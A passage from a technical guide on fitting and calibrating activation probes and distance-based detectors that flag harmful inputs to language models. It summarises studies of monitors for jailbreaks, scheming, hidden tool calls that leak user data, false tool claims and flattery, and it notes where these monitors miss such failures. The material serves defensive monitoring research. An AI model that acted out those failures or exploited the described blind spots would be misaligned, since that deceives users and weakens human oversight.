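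Categories with distinct directions may not form separate clusters. Their means could differ while their activations still merge into one continuous cloud. The 55 nearly parallel subcategory probes described earlier suggest a dominant shared direction, though that may come from their common sources. An auditor drawing one region per category should first check for gaps between them.

### Checking what the clusters follow

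Even well-separated clusters may reflect topic or dataset instead of harm. The adjusted Rand index measures how well a clustering agrees with a set of labels, by counting the pairs of examples that both put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random groups. In the running example, with every example at x = 3 or beyond labelled as a sensitive topic, k-means gives:

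| Groups | Average silhouette | Agreement with harm | Agreement with topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The auditor can compute the same index for the source dataset, prompt length and format. The index is informative only if each topic includes both harmful and harmless examples and comes from more than one dataset. Otherwise, the auditor can't distinguish agreement with harm from agreement with topic or dataset.

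In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of prompt that a model should or does refuse, drawn from four datasets. For each kind, they took the mean activation in Gemma 2 9B and subtracted the mean for benign prompts. They then clustered the 11 directions by cosine similarity. The silhouette score was highest with two clusters. One held seven safety-related kinds, and the other held four kinds of request that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities.

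All four kinds in the second cluster come from one dataset, CoCoNot, so the split could reflect the dataset rather than the type of refusal. However, CoCoNot's own safety prompts joined the safety cluster. Their direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the six other safety directions and 0.64 with the four other CoCoNot directions. This suggests that refusal type explains the split better than dataset does, but the evidence comes from one group of 32 prompts.

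To check whether topic explained the clusters, Joad and colleagues had a language model label each prompt's subject without seeing its category or dataset. Each of the 11 kinds of refusal covered many of the 18 subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them. This rules out a simple match between topic and cluster, though the mix of topics could still differ enough between kinds of refusal to influence the directions.

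They then had a language model rewrite each prompt to keep its topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and they rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts. Adding the new direction to the model's activations changed the reasons it gave for refusing 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited those limits rose from 6 to 26. Three other kinds of rewrite produced gains of only between 4 and 7 refusals, and two produced none.

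The rewriting test measures how a direction affects replies, but an auditor can adapt it to clusters by rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones on the same topic and assigning both versions to the existing clusters. If both versions fall in the same cluster for most pairs, the clusters reflect topic or wording. If the harmless versions move to clusters of other harmless prompts, including ones from different datasets, the clusters reflect harm.

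## How many labelled examples are needed to fit and check a boundary

The ten examples used earlier to illustrate nearest neighbours, five from each class, are enough to fit a good flat boundary. LDA estimates pooled variances of 5 and 0.5 from them (the true values are 5 and 1) and sets weights of 0.6 and 6 with a cut-off of 10.5. This rule catches 95% of new harmful points and flags 5% of new harmless ones. LDA with the exact means and variances catches 98% and flags 6%.

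The same five harmless examples are far too few for a boundary based on Mahalanobis distance. If the auditor sets the cutoff at the distance of the farthest example, the rule flags P = (6, 0) but also about half of all new harmless points. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the method, and the difference between methods grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

### What each method has to estimate

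A linear rule in d dimensions has d weights and a cut-off. A full covariance matrix has one variance per dimension and one covariance for every pair of dimensions, for a total of d(d + 1)/2 numbers.

| What the auditor estimates | 256 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 256 | 4,096 |
| A mean and a diagonal covariance | 512 | 8,192 |
| A full covariance | 32,896 | 8,390,656 |
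| Five full covariances, for a mixture | 164,480 | 41,953,280 |

Nearest-neighbour and kernel methods need stored examples near every point they will judge, even though they have no fixed set of parameters to estimate. The number of examples of the rarest kind of request therefore matters more than the total. If questions from poison-control staff make up 0.1% of harmless traffic, a random sample of 10,000 harmless requests contains about ten of them. With k = 20, at least half of the neighbours of a new poison-control question then come from other kinds of request, even if the question is typical of its kind.

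### Why a probe can have more weights than examples

A common rule of thumb for regression is to have ten examples of the rarer class per weight. For a probe on 4,096 dimensions, that would mean 40,960 harmful examples. Probes work with far fewer because a useful score doesn't require accurate weights.

Suppose two round Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 1 in every direction and means five standard deviations apart. With 100 examples per class, the estimated mean difference points 61° away from the true one. Scoring inputs by their dot product with this estimate still gives an AUROC of 0.96, because errors spread over thousands of unrelated directions mostly cancel in the sum. Ten examples per class give 0.73, and 1,000 give 0.999. Estimation errors matter more with real activations, because ordinary inputs vary widely along some directions, and an error along one of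 those lowers the AUROC much more than an error elsewhere.

Logistic regression needs a penalty on large weights when there are fewer examples than weights. If the penalty is on the squared length of the weight vector, the best weight vector is always a weighted sum of the fitting examples. With 200 examples, fitting therefore means choosing at most 200 numbers instead of 4,096 separate weights, and the penalty restricts those numbers further.

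*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a question. Across six models, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labelled examples and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. The last doubling, from 450 to 900, added 0.01 to 0.02. Results stayed stable as the strength of the regularisation penalty varied a thousandfold.

### The covariance trap

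A full covariance can fail badly even when the auditor has more examples than dimensions. Suppose that the harmless class is a round Gaussian cloud in 256 dimensions and the auditor has 500 examples of it. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those 500 examples from their own mean is about 256, exactly what the theory predicts for a known covariance. For new examples from the same class, the average is

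d(n² − 1) / [n(n − d − 2)],

where n is the number of fitting examples. With n = 500 and d = 256, this comes to 529.

The 99th percentile of the fitted examples' squared distances is about 292, while 95% of new harmless inputs lie between roughly 410 and 670. A cut at 292 therefore flags practically every new harmless input, but an auditor who checks only the fitted examples would miss the problem because the cut flags just 1% of them.

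The cause is the inverse of the estimated covariance. Every direction has a true variance of 1, but the estimates along the axes fitted to the 500 examples run from about 0.08 to 2.9. The fitted examples vary so little along the narrowest axis because the procedure chose it as the direction in which they vary least. New examples still have a variance of 1 along it, and dividing by 0.08 multiplies their squared deviation by about 12.

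With 260 examples, the average for new inputs would be about 33,000. With ten examples per dimension, the average falls to 285, but a cutoff at the 99th percentile of the examples used for fitting still flags nearly a fifth of new harmless inputs instead of 1%.

Three remedies fix different parts of the problem. The table compares them for harmful inputs that lie ten standard deviations from the harmless mean in one direction and otherwise vary as harmless ones do. Every row uses a threshold that flags 1% of a large held-out set of harmless examples.

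| Covariance | Average squared distance, fitted | Average squared distance, new | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 500 examples | 256 | 529 | about 60% |
| The same, mixed half and half with a round one | 224 | 288 | about 90% |
| Estimated after reduction to 50 dimensions | 50 | 56 | nearly all, or 1% |
| Known exactly | 256 | 256 | 93% |

Held-out calibration moves the threshold from 292 to about 700, which restores the intended false-positive rate. It can't improve the distances, so the boundary now misses a third of the harmful inputs that the exact covariance would catch. Shrinkage recovers most of them by raising the smallest estimated variances. This example favours shrinkage because the true cloud is round, like the covariance that shrinkage mixes in. Even with shrinkage, new inputs remain farther away than fitted ones, so the auditor still needs held-out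 examples to set the threshold.

Reducing the dimensions makes the covariance easy to estimate, but the result depends on which directions remain. If the harmful inputs' shift lies within the 50 directions kept, the rule catches nearly all of them. If the shift lies outside, the rule flags harmful inputs no more often than harmless ones. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps the directions with the most variance to avoid magnifying noise by dividing by very small variances. This discards any signal of harm in the low-variance directions.

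### The trap in a real model

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how the number of examples used to estimate the covariance affects the detection of unfamiliar kinds of request to a digital assistant. They trained a small language model, with 768-dimensional activations, on five examples of each familiar kind. They then used Mahalanobis distance to detect the unfamiliar kinds, varying only the number of examples used for the covariance.

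The AUROC rose from 0.850 with 60 examples to 0.989 with 30,000. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar requests, the share of familiar ones flagged fell from 38% to 4%. The activations already contained the information needed to separate the two groups, so the earlier errors came from a poor covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, probably because the activations varied mainly along a limited number of directions.

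Talur and colleagues found that shrinkage made up for much of the shortage of examples. Mixing 10% of a spherical covariance into the estimate raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949 with 15 examples and from 0.943 to 0.948 with 750, but made no difference with 1,500. A diagonal covariance worked almost as well with 15 examples (0.948), but was slightly worse than the full covariance with 1,500 (0.957 against 0.961).

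More data or more shrinkage can't fix every failure of this kind. Whitening scales down the directions in which a class varies most, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes limits to how much shrinkage can help when the useful signal lies in those directions.

### Learning curves for probes

A learning curve shows how accuracy rises with the number of fitting examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) has the most detailed set of curves for activation probes. Checkervarty fitted probes for three concepts in Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. For one set of curves, four language models wrote the fitting examples from prompts describing the kinds of conversation in the test. A second set used real examples from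 the same sources as the test. Both classes were equally common throughout.

The table gives the average AUROC. The synthetic figures are averages over the four models that wrote the examples.

| Concept and source | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, synthetic | 0.804 | 0.884 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.933 (590) |
| High-stakes, real | 0.733 | 0.840 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.961 (590) |
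| Harmful reply, synthetic | 0.639 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.891 (590) |
| Harmful reply, real | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.948 (170) |
| Follows instruction, synthetic | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.706 | 0.749 | 0.841 (590) |
| Follows instruction, real | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.932 | 0.969 (300) |

With 80 examples, probes for the two concepts closest to harm detection come within a few hundredths of their final AUROC. A probe for instruction-following needs several times as many. The result for harmful replies is more convincing than most because three of its four test sets pair each prompt with both a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the prompt's topic scores no better than chance on those sets.

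To explain the difference, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC as a function of the number of examples n:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / [1 + (n/m)^−k].

The curve rises from a floor L to a ceiling U at a steepness set by k, and is halfway between them at m examples. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

When the probe trained only on the kind of conversation in its test, m was 7 to 11 for all three concepts, so the larger figure for instruction-following does not mean that each kind of failure is hard to learn. The concepts differ in how much training on one kind of example helps with another. For example, a probe trained to detect one instruction-following failure, unjustified refusals, learns little about detecting replies that contradict their source. Probes fitted on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC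 of 0.98 on the other synthetic kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following.

This leads to a way of estimating the number of examples in advance. List the K kinds of input that the concept covers, collect a few dozen examples of each, fit a probe on one kind at a time and measure its average AUROC on the others, T. The mixed set then needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

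times as many examples as a single kind. With six kinds and T = 0.8, the multiplier is 3, so m rises from about 10 to about 30. That is only the halfway point. If k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many, or 270.

The multiplier was within a factor of two of the measured one for 12 of 14 test sets with real examples and 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. It is based on three concepts, and for a third of the non-flat fitted curves, the uncertainty about m spans more than a factor of ten. The harm probe also needed more data on some other models, and was still improving at 590 examples on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B.

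The headline figure of 80 examples also excludes a separate set of labelled real conversations, which was used to decide when to stop training the synthetic probes. This set contained 290 to 1,908 conversations, depending on the concept. An auditor with only 80 labelled examples in total should expect worse results.

More examples don't always help. If accuracy levels off below the required level, the probe needs different examples. An instruction probe fitted on examples from Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.778 at 80 examples to 0.712 at 590 when the prompts used to generate the examples described the concept but not the test conversations. Probes fitted on a single kind of synthetic example levelled off at a median of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept, while those fitted on real examples reached 0.99 or 1.00.

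Production detectors can use far more data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 weights on over a million passages, all labelled by a language model. The probe scores every token of long sessions in which a model uses tools. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages. The study does not show that a million labels were necessary, but its probe has to locate harm within a conversation, which is harder than sorting whole prompts.

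### When harmful examples are rare

Auditors usually have plenty of harmless examples and few harmful ones. They can discard harmless examples until the classes are equal or keep them all. For a mean difference, the squared error of the estimated direction is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₀,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. With five of each, this is 0.4. With five harmful examples and 1,750 harmless ones, it is 0.2. Keeping the extra harmless examples is therefore worth about as much as doubling both classes, and no number of them can achieve more than that.

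Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear probes with one to ten positive examples. One task was to detect spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest answers as negative examples. They weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally.

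Adding extra negative examples to balanced training sets raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty. The extra negatives slightly lowered detection of text-message spam, which the probes hadn't trained on, at every training-set size.

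Doubling the number of positives with synthetic examples written by GPT-4o mini improved performance about as much as doubling it with real ones. Performance fell when synthetic examples brought the positives to ten or twenty times their original number, apparently because the probes adapted to GPT-4o mini's style.

The study's evidence doesn't justify its optimistic title when the task is harm detection. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked. An auditor looking for a subtle or unfamiliar harm can't filter out the difficult cases this way.

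### Choosing a classifier, and wrong labels

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared five classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 113 two-class datasets. The classifiers were logistic regression, logistic regression after dimension reduction, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. With up to 1,024 balanced examples, plain logistic regression was most often the best.

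They then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95% and the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%, to test whether probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder would add anything to the standard classifiers. On average, those probes did not. The tests do not rank the five standard classifiers against one another under scarce or unbalanced data. For wrong labels, they compared logistic regression with a sparse-autoencoder probe, and logistic regression did better on average.

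With very few examples, most of the classifiers scored perfectly on the validation data, so validation scores could not show which was best. With so little data, an auditor is better off choosing a simple method in advance than trying many and keeping an arbitrary winner.

Random label errors shrink the measured difference between the class means without changing its direction. If a share e of each class has the wrong label, the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the auditor needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples to estimate its direction equally accurately. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% errors and 4 times as many at 25%. Label errors in the test set also cap the measured AUROC, so with 10% of the labels wrong in each class, even a score that separates the true classes perfectly reaches only 0.90.

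Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones, because more data with the same errors reproduces them. One-class detectors are particularly vulnerable to such errors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a class that was included in its normal training data, and 0.911 after the study removed that class from training. Unnoticed harmful requests in a large "harmless" dataset could lower a detector's AUROC in the same way.

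A fitted probe can help find labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues examined sentences that were labelled grammatical but that logistic regression classified with high confidence as ungrammatical, and found that most were ungrammatical. Reviewing the strongest disagreements first is an efficient use of limited human labelling.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A few dozen examples can be enough to produce a good ranking, but they are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among 100 held-out harmless examples, the true false-positive rate averages about 1%, but there is a 37% chance that it is higher than that.

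To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, the auditor needs at least

log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

harmless examples. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, works out the numbers. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the scores, so it applies to activations as well as to images of factory parts.

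| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With only these minimum numbers of examples, the auditor has to put the cut at the highest score in the set. With more examples, the cut can be lower and catch more harm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how much a cut set with few examples can miss. A detector of high-stakes inputs that combined text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957, but only 69 negative examples were available to set its cut. The cut was meant to flag at most 5% of negative inputs, but on the test set it flagged just 0.7% of them and caught only 64% of high-stakes inputs.

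The examples must also be independent. Ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten independent examples, nor do a hundred tokens from one conversation count as a hundred. In one of Gao's tests, a web-browsing agent produced many steps to score, but the harmless ones came from only 23 task templates. That was too few templates even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

Checking every message in a conversation raises the chance of a false positive. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it flags at least one message in 40% of harmless ten-message conversations and 64% of harmless twenty-message ones. To control the false-positive rate per conversation, an auditor should take the highest score from each harmless conversation and use those scores to set the threshold.

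All these guarantees depend on later inputs resembling the calibration examples. When Gao tested whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in its data, 100 negative calibration cases were enough to support a 10% limit on false positives, but the detectors flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of negative test cases. If the calibration and test cases came from the same source, a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time. More calibration examples of the old kind would not have helped. Schwarz's thresholds similarly failed on matched requests despite 479 harmless examples.

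### How many examples a test needs

The auditor needs another set of examples to test the finished rule, and the same arithmetic applies. If a rule flags none of 250 harmless prompts, as the Llama probe did on XSTest, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. (A two-sided 95% interval, which some studies report, extends to 1.5%.) To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

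Measuring a detection rate takes fewer examples because auditors rarely need to know it so precisely. Catching 95 of 100 harmful prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of 89% to 98%. Catching 950 of 1,000 narrows the interval to between 93.5% and 96.2%.

The acceptable false-positive rate, and with it the size of the test, depends on how common harmful requests are. The precision of a detector, the share of its flags that are right, is

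π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR],

where π is the share of inputs that are harmful, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses this formula to compare detectors of AI-generated images, and finds that their order can reverse when such images are rare.

In the first section's example, one request in 1,000 is harmful and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. Even if it catches 95% of harmful requests, only about 9% of its flags are correct, and catching every harmful request would barely change this. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 49%. Raising that share to 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, and demonstrating a rate that low takes about 28,000 harmless test prompts with no false positives.

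The exact rate of harmful requests is usually unknown, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests running checks only where the stakes are high, such as before a large payment, because harmful cases are a larger share of the inputs there.

### Matching the method to the data

The numbers below come from the calculations and experiments above, and are rough starting points for activations with a few thousand dimensions. A difficult concept or a very mixed set of harms can require several times as many examples.

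| Method or step | Examples needed | Remedy when data are short | Sign that there were too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference or penalised linear probe | 50 to several hundred in total, covering every kind of harm that the others don't help to detect | Keep all harmless examples, weight the classes equally, strengthen the penalty | Held-out AUROC still rises clearly when the number doubles |
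| Gaussian with a full covariance | More than ten per dimension | Shrink the covariance, or reduce the dimensions first | Held-out harmless examples lie much farther from the mean than fitted ones |
| Gaussian with a diagonal or shrunken covariance | Tens to hundreds | Share one covariance among several groups | Distances change markedly when the auditor refits on half the examples |
| Nearest neighbours | At least k of every kind, including rare ones | Lower k, reduce the dimensions, add examples of rare kinds | Verdicts change with k or when a few stored examples are removed |
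| Kernel density estimate | Impractical without reducing the dimensions | Reduce to about a dozen informative numbers | Held-out examples get far lower densities than stored ones |
| Clusters or mixtures | As for a Gaussian, but within every cluster | Use fewer clusters and diagonal covariances | Clusters change between random halves of the data |
| Threshold | 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% limit, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% | Accept a higher limit, or send flags to a second check | Even the highest calibration score can't support the limit |
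| Final test | As for the threshold, plus 100 to 1,000 harmful examples | Report the interval instead of a single rate | The interval includes rates that would make the detector unusable |

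## How each boundary behaves on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold's error rates hold only for inputs like those used to set it. For other inputs, the outcome depends on the form of the boundary. For example, the point R = (0, −8) is unlike either class. A linear probe fitted by LDA passes R because its score of −24 is below the cut-off of 6.1. A harmless-only rule flags R because R's Mahalanobis distance from the harmless mean is 8.0, above the cut-off of 3.03. A two-class rule that subtracts the distance to the harmful mean from the distance to the harmless mean gives 8.0 − 11.7 = −3.7. It passes R because R is closer to the harmless class, although it is far from both.

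We can also test two points in other directions, (20, 0) and (4, 9). If the horizontal axis again measures how sensitive a topic is and the vertical axis how harmful the requested action is, then (20, 0) is a legitimate request on a far more sensitive topic than any in the examples, and (4, 9) is a request for a far more harmful action.

| Rule | R = (0, −8) | (20, 0) | (4, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
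| Linear probe (LDA), cut-off 6.1 | −24 (passes) | 16 (flagged) | 30.2 (flagged) |
| Harmless-only distance, cut-off 3.03 | 8.0 (flagged) | 6.7 (flagged) | 9.1 (flagged) |
| Two-class difference, cut-off 0 | −3.7 (passes) | −9.6 (passes) | +3.1 (flagged) |

LDA flags the legitimate request because its score keeps rising with topic sensitivity, even far beyond the examples. The harmless-only rule flags every unfamiliar input. The two-class difference classifies (20, 0) and (4, 9) correctly, but only because each happens to lie nearer to its own class.

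Unfamiliar inputs can therefore cause two kinds of error. The harmless-only rule raises a false alarm if R is an ordinary request in a new format, and the other two rules miss R if it is a new kind of attack. A test with new attacks but no new harmless inputs favours the harmless-only rule, while one with new harmless inputs but no new attacks favours the other two.

### Harms kept out of training

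Testing a detector on an unfamiliar harm is difficult because developers train most safety classifiers on very large collections of known harms. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, solve this by training their own classifiers on a restricted set. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 labelled training conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure. Seven of its test sets each contain one of those failures:

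- jailbreaks
- false claims that a software tool exists or has worked
- tool calls that the assistant hides from the user, such as emailing user data to a third party
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- advice that subtly pushes users to act against their own interests

They trained guard models, which are language models that classify a whole conversation as safe or unsafe. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-token activations on safe training conversations, and added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score:

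combined score = guard score + λ · distance.

λ is the largest weight that does not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so no unfamiliar example influences it. The threshold flags 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data.

The table gives the share of unsafe conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the other six kinds of failure as well, without using the distance.

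| Test set | Guard model | Guard model plus distance | Guard model trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
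| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that the distance raises average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%. Those averages include one test set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already catches 90.8%. On the other seven test sets, which contain unfamiliar failures, average recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1%, so the detector still misses more than three fifths of these failures on average.

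Training on more kinds of harm helped more than adding the distance, although some of that gain comes from overlap between the test sets. Adding only the hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, nearly as much as adding all six other sets did. Recall stayed below 2% on insecure code, which resembles none of the other kinds of harm.

How much the distance helped depended on the choice of activation. Feng and colleagues also tried averages and maximums over tokens, and activations from the original model before guard training. Those choices gave averages of 39.3% to 40.6% over all eight sets, barely above the guard model's 38.8%.

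### Why some failures stayed almost invisible

The guard models detected no insecure code at any of the six model sizes tested, and almost no deception about tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that if the only tool calls in a guard model's training data are successful ones labelled safe, the model learns to classify every tool call as safe. The text of a conversation with this kind of deception may also look ordinary apart from one false sentence at the end.

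That last problem limits another novelty score they tested, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Flattery raises perplexity on many words of a reply, but a false claim about a tool raises it on only a few, so averaging over the conversation hides the increase.

Feng and colleagues note a different problem with Mahalanobis distance. A model's activations can merge distinctions that did not matter in training, so an unfamiliar conversation may look more familiar than it is. They examined the main directions of variation in the activations of a Qwen2.5 32B guard model and found that familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. The tool failures and insecure code lay farthest from this line and gained the most, in relative terms, from adding the distance, but recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

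The way they combined the scores may also have reduced the gain. They say they aim to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a weighted sum a very low guard score can cancel a large distance. For example, R has an LDA score of −24 and a distance of 8.0, so the sum reaches LDA's cut-off of 6.1 only if λ exceeds about 3.8. In practice λ would have to be even higher, because adding the distance also raises the scores of ordinary harmless points, which raises the cut-off. A separate limit on the distance flags R whatever its LDA score.

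### Harmless conversations in a new language

To measure how often safe conversations are wrongly flagged, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 98.4%. Perplexity gave a much better trade-off on this test. It flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and raised average recall on the seven failures to 36.3%, compared with 38.1% for the distance.

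Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian cut the false-positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, with average recall unchanged. It may seem surprising that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but a short calculation, which is not from the study, shows how they can. Suppose a new group makes up a share ε of the fitting examples and varies around its own centre as the others do around theirs. If the squared distance to its centre was s before the group was included, it becomes

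(1 − ε)²s / (1 + ε(1 − ε)s),

which is always less than 1/ε. The new examples add variance in exactly the direction in which they differ from the rest, and the distance divides by that variance. With 20 examples among at most 85,164, the centre of the Swahili group can be no more than about 65 units away, however far it was before. Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of distances. Each conversation's own variation adds to the distance of the centre, so some Swahili conversations can still exceed the threshold.

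After the repair, the rate is still 7.6%, well above the intended 1%, and an auditor can only add examples of a group after noticing that group. The same calculation applies to harmful conversations added to the harmless set by mistake, so a person should read new examples before adding them. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the result does not show whether the repaired detector would catch them.

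### Scoring against both classes

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) aims to reduce false alarms on new harmless inputs by measuring distances to both classes. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this three-stage method for models that take both images and text, in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*.

To choose a layer, Hua and colleagues recorded the last token's activation at every layer for 100 matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. They scored each layer on three measures: the width of the margin in a linear support vector machine, the silhouette score, and the distance between the class means divided by the average distance within the classes. They then put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. Across layers, this average correlated with the detectors' later performance at above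 0.8. For LLaVA, which has 32 layers, the method selected layers 14 to 16. With unpaired prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench, it selected layers 17, 19 and 20 instead, so the choice of layer depends somewhat on which prompts are compared.

The second stage trains a small neural network to reduce each activation from about 4,096 numbers to 256. One part of the training loss pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes examples from different datasets apart. Another part pushes the mean of all harmful examples away from the mean of all harmless ones.

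The third stage computes one of two scores:

- The Mahalanobis version fits a Gaussian to each training dataset, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. It subtracts the distance to the nearest harmful dataset from the distance to the nearest harmless one.
- The neighbour version rescales the reduced vectors to length 1 and uses the difference in neighbour distances introduced earlier, with k = 50.

The plain difference of Mahalanobis distances and the log-likelihood ratio can rank inputs in different orders, because the ratio uses squared distances. Hua and colleagues describe the two as monotonically related, which would make the orders the same. In the running example, the plain difference is −3.7 for R and −5 for the harmless mean, so R looks slightly more suspicious than a typical harmless request. The log-likelihood ratio is −35.4 for R and −11.4 for the harmless mean, so R looks much safer. The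 plain difference is the more cautious score here, although it still passes R.

### Results on a held-out attack type

Hua and colleagues fitted the detectors on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs. The harmful ones included two types of attack from the JailbreakV-28K collection, and the test used a third type, in which the request appears as text inside an image. The other test inputs also came from sources outside the training data. They included 450 harmless questions about photographs and the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, so the test measures both how often the detectors miss harmful inputs and how often they flag harmless ones.

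The table shows averages over 20 training runs, using the layer with the highest AUROC for each detector.

| Model | Score | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Mahalanobis | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA 7B | Neighbours | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Neighbours | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
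| InternVL3 8B | Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | Neighbours | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |

The scores rank attacks above harmless inputs very well, but the false-positive rates are too high for most services. Hua and colleagues chose each threshold on held-out training data to balance false positives against missed attacks, and the unfamiliar harmless inputs scored higher than the familiar ones. They suggest that a deployed system could use a stricter threshold, and they expect the high AUROC to keep detection high. An AUROC of 0.986 does not guarantee this, because a score with that AUROC could still catch no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% if the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs scored above every attack.

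Results also varied between training runs. For the neighbour score on LLaVA, the false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points and was as low as 1.7% in one run. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to fitting a network with about a million weights on only 2,000 examples.

### What each stage contributes

Hua and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the AUROC at layer 16 of LLaVA.

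| Version | Mahalanobis | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.986 | 0.977 |
| Average over the last five tokens | 0.925 | 0.908 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.738 | 0.727 |
| 256 directions with the most variance, instead of the trained network | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| All 4,096 dimensions, no reduction | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Network trained without separating harmful from harmless | 0.906 | 0.880 |
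| Network trained without grouping by dataset | 0.924 | 0.892 |

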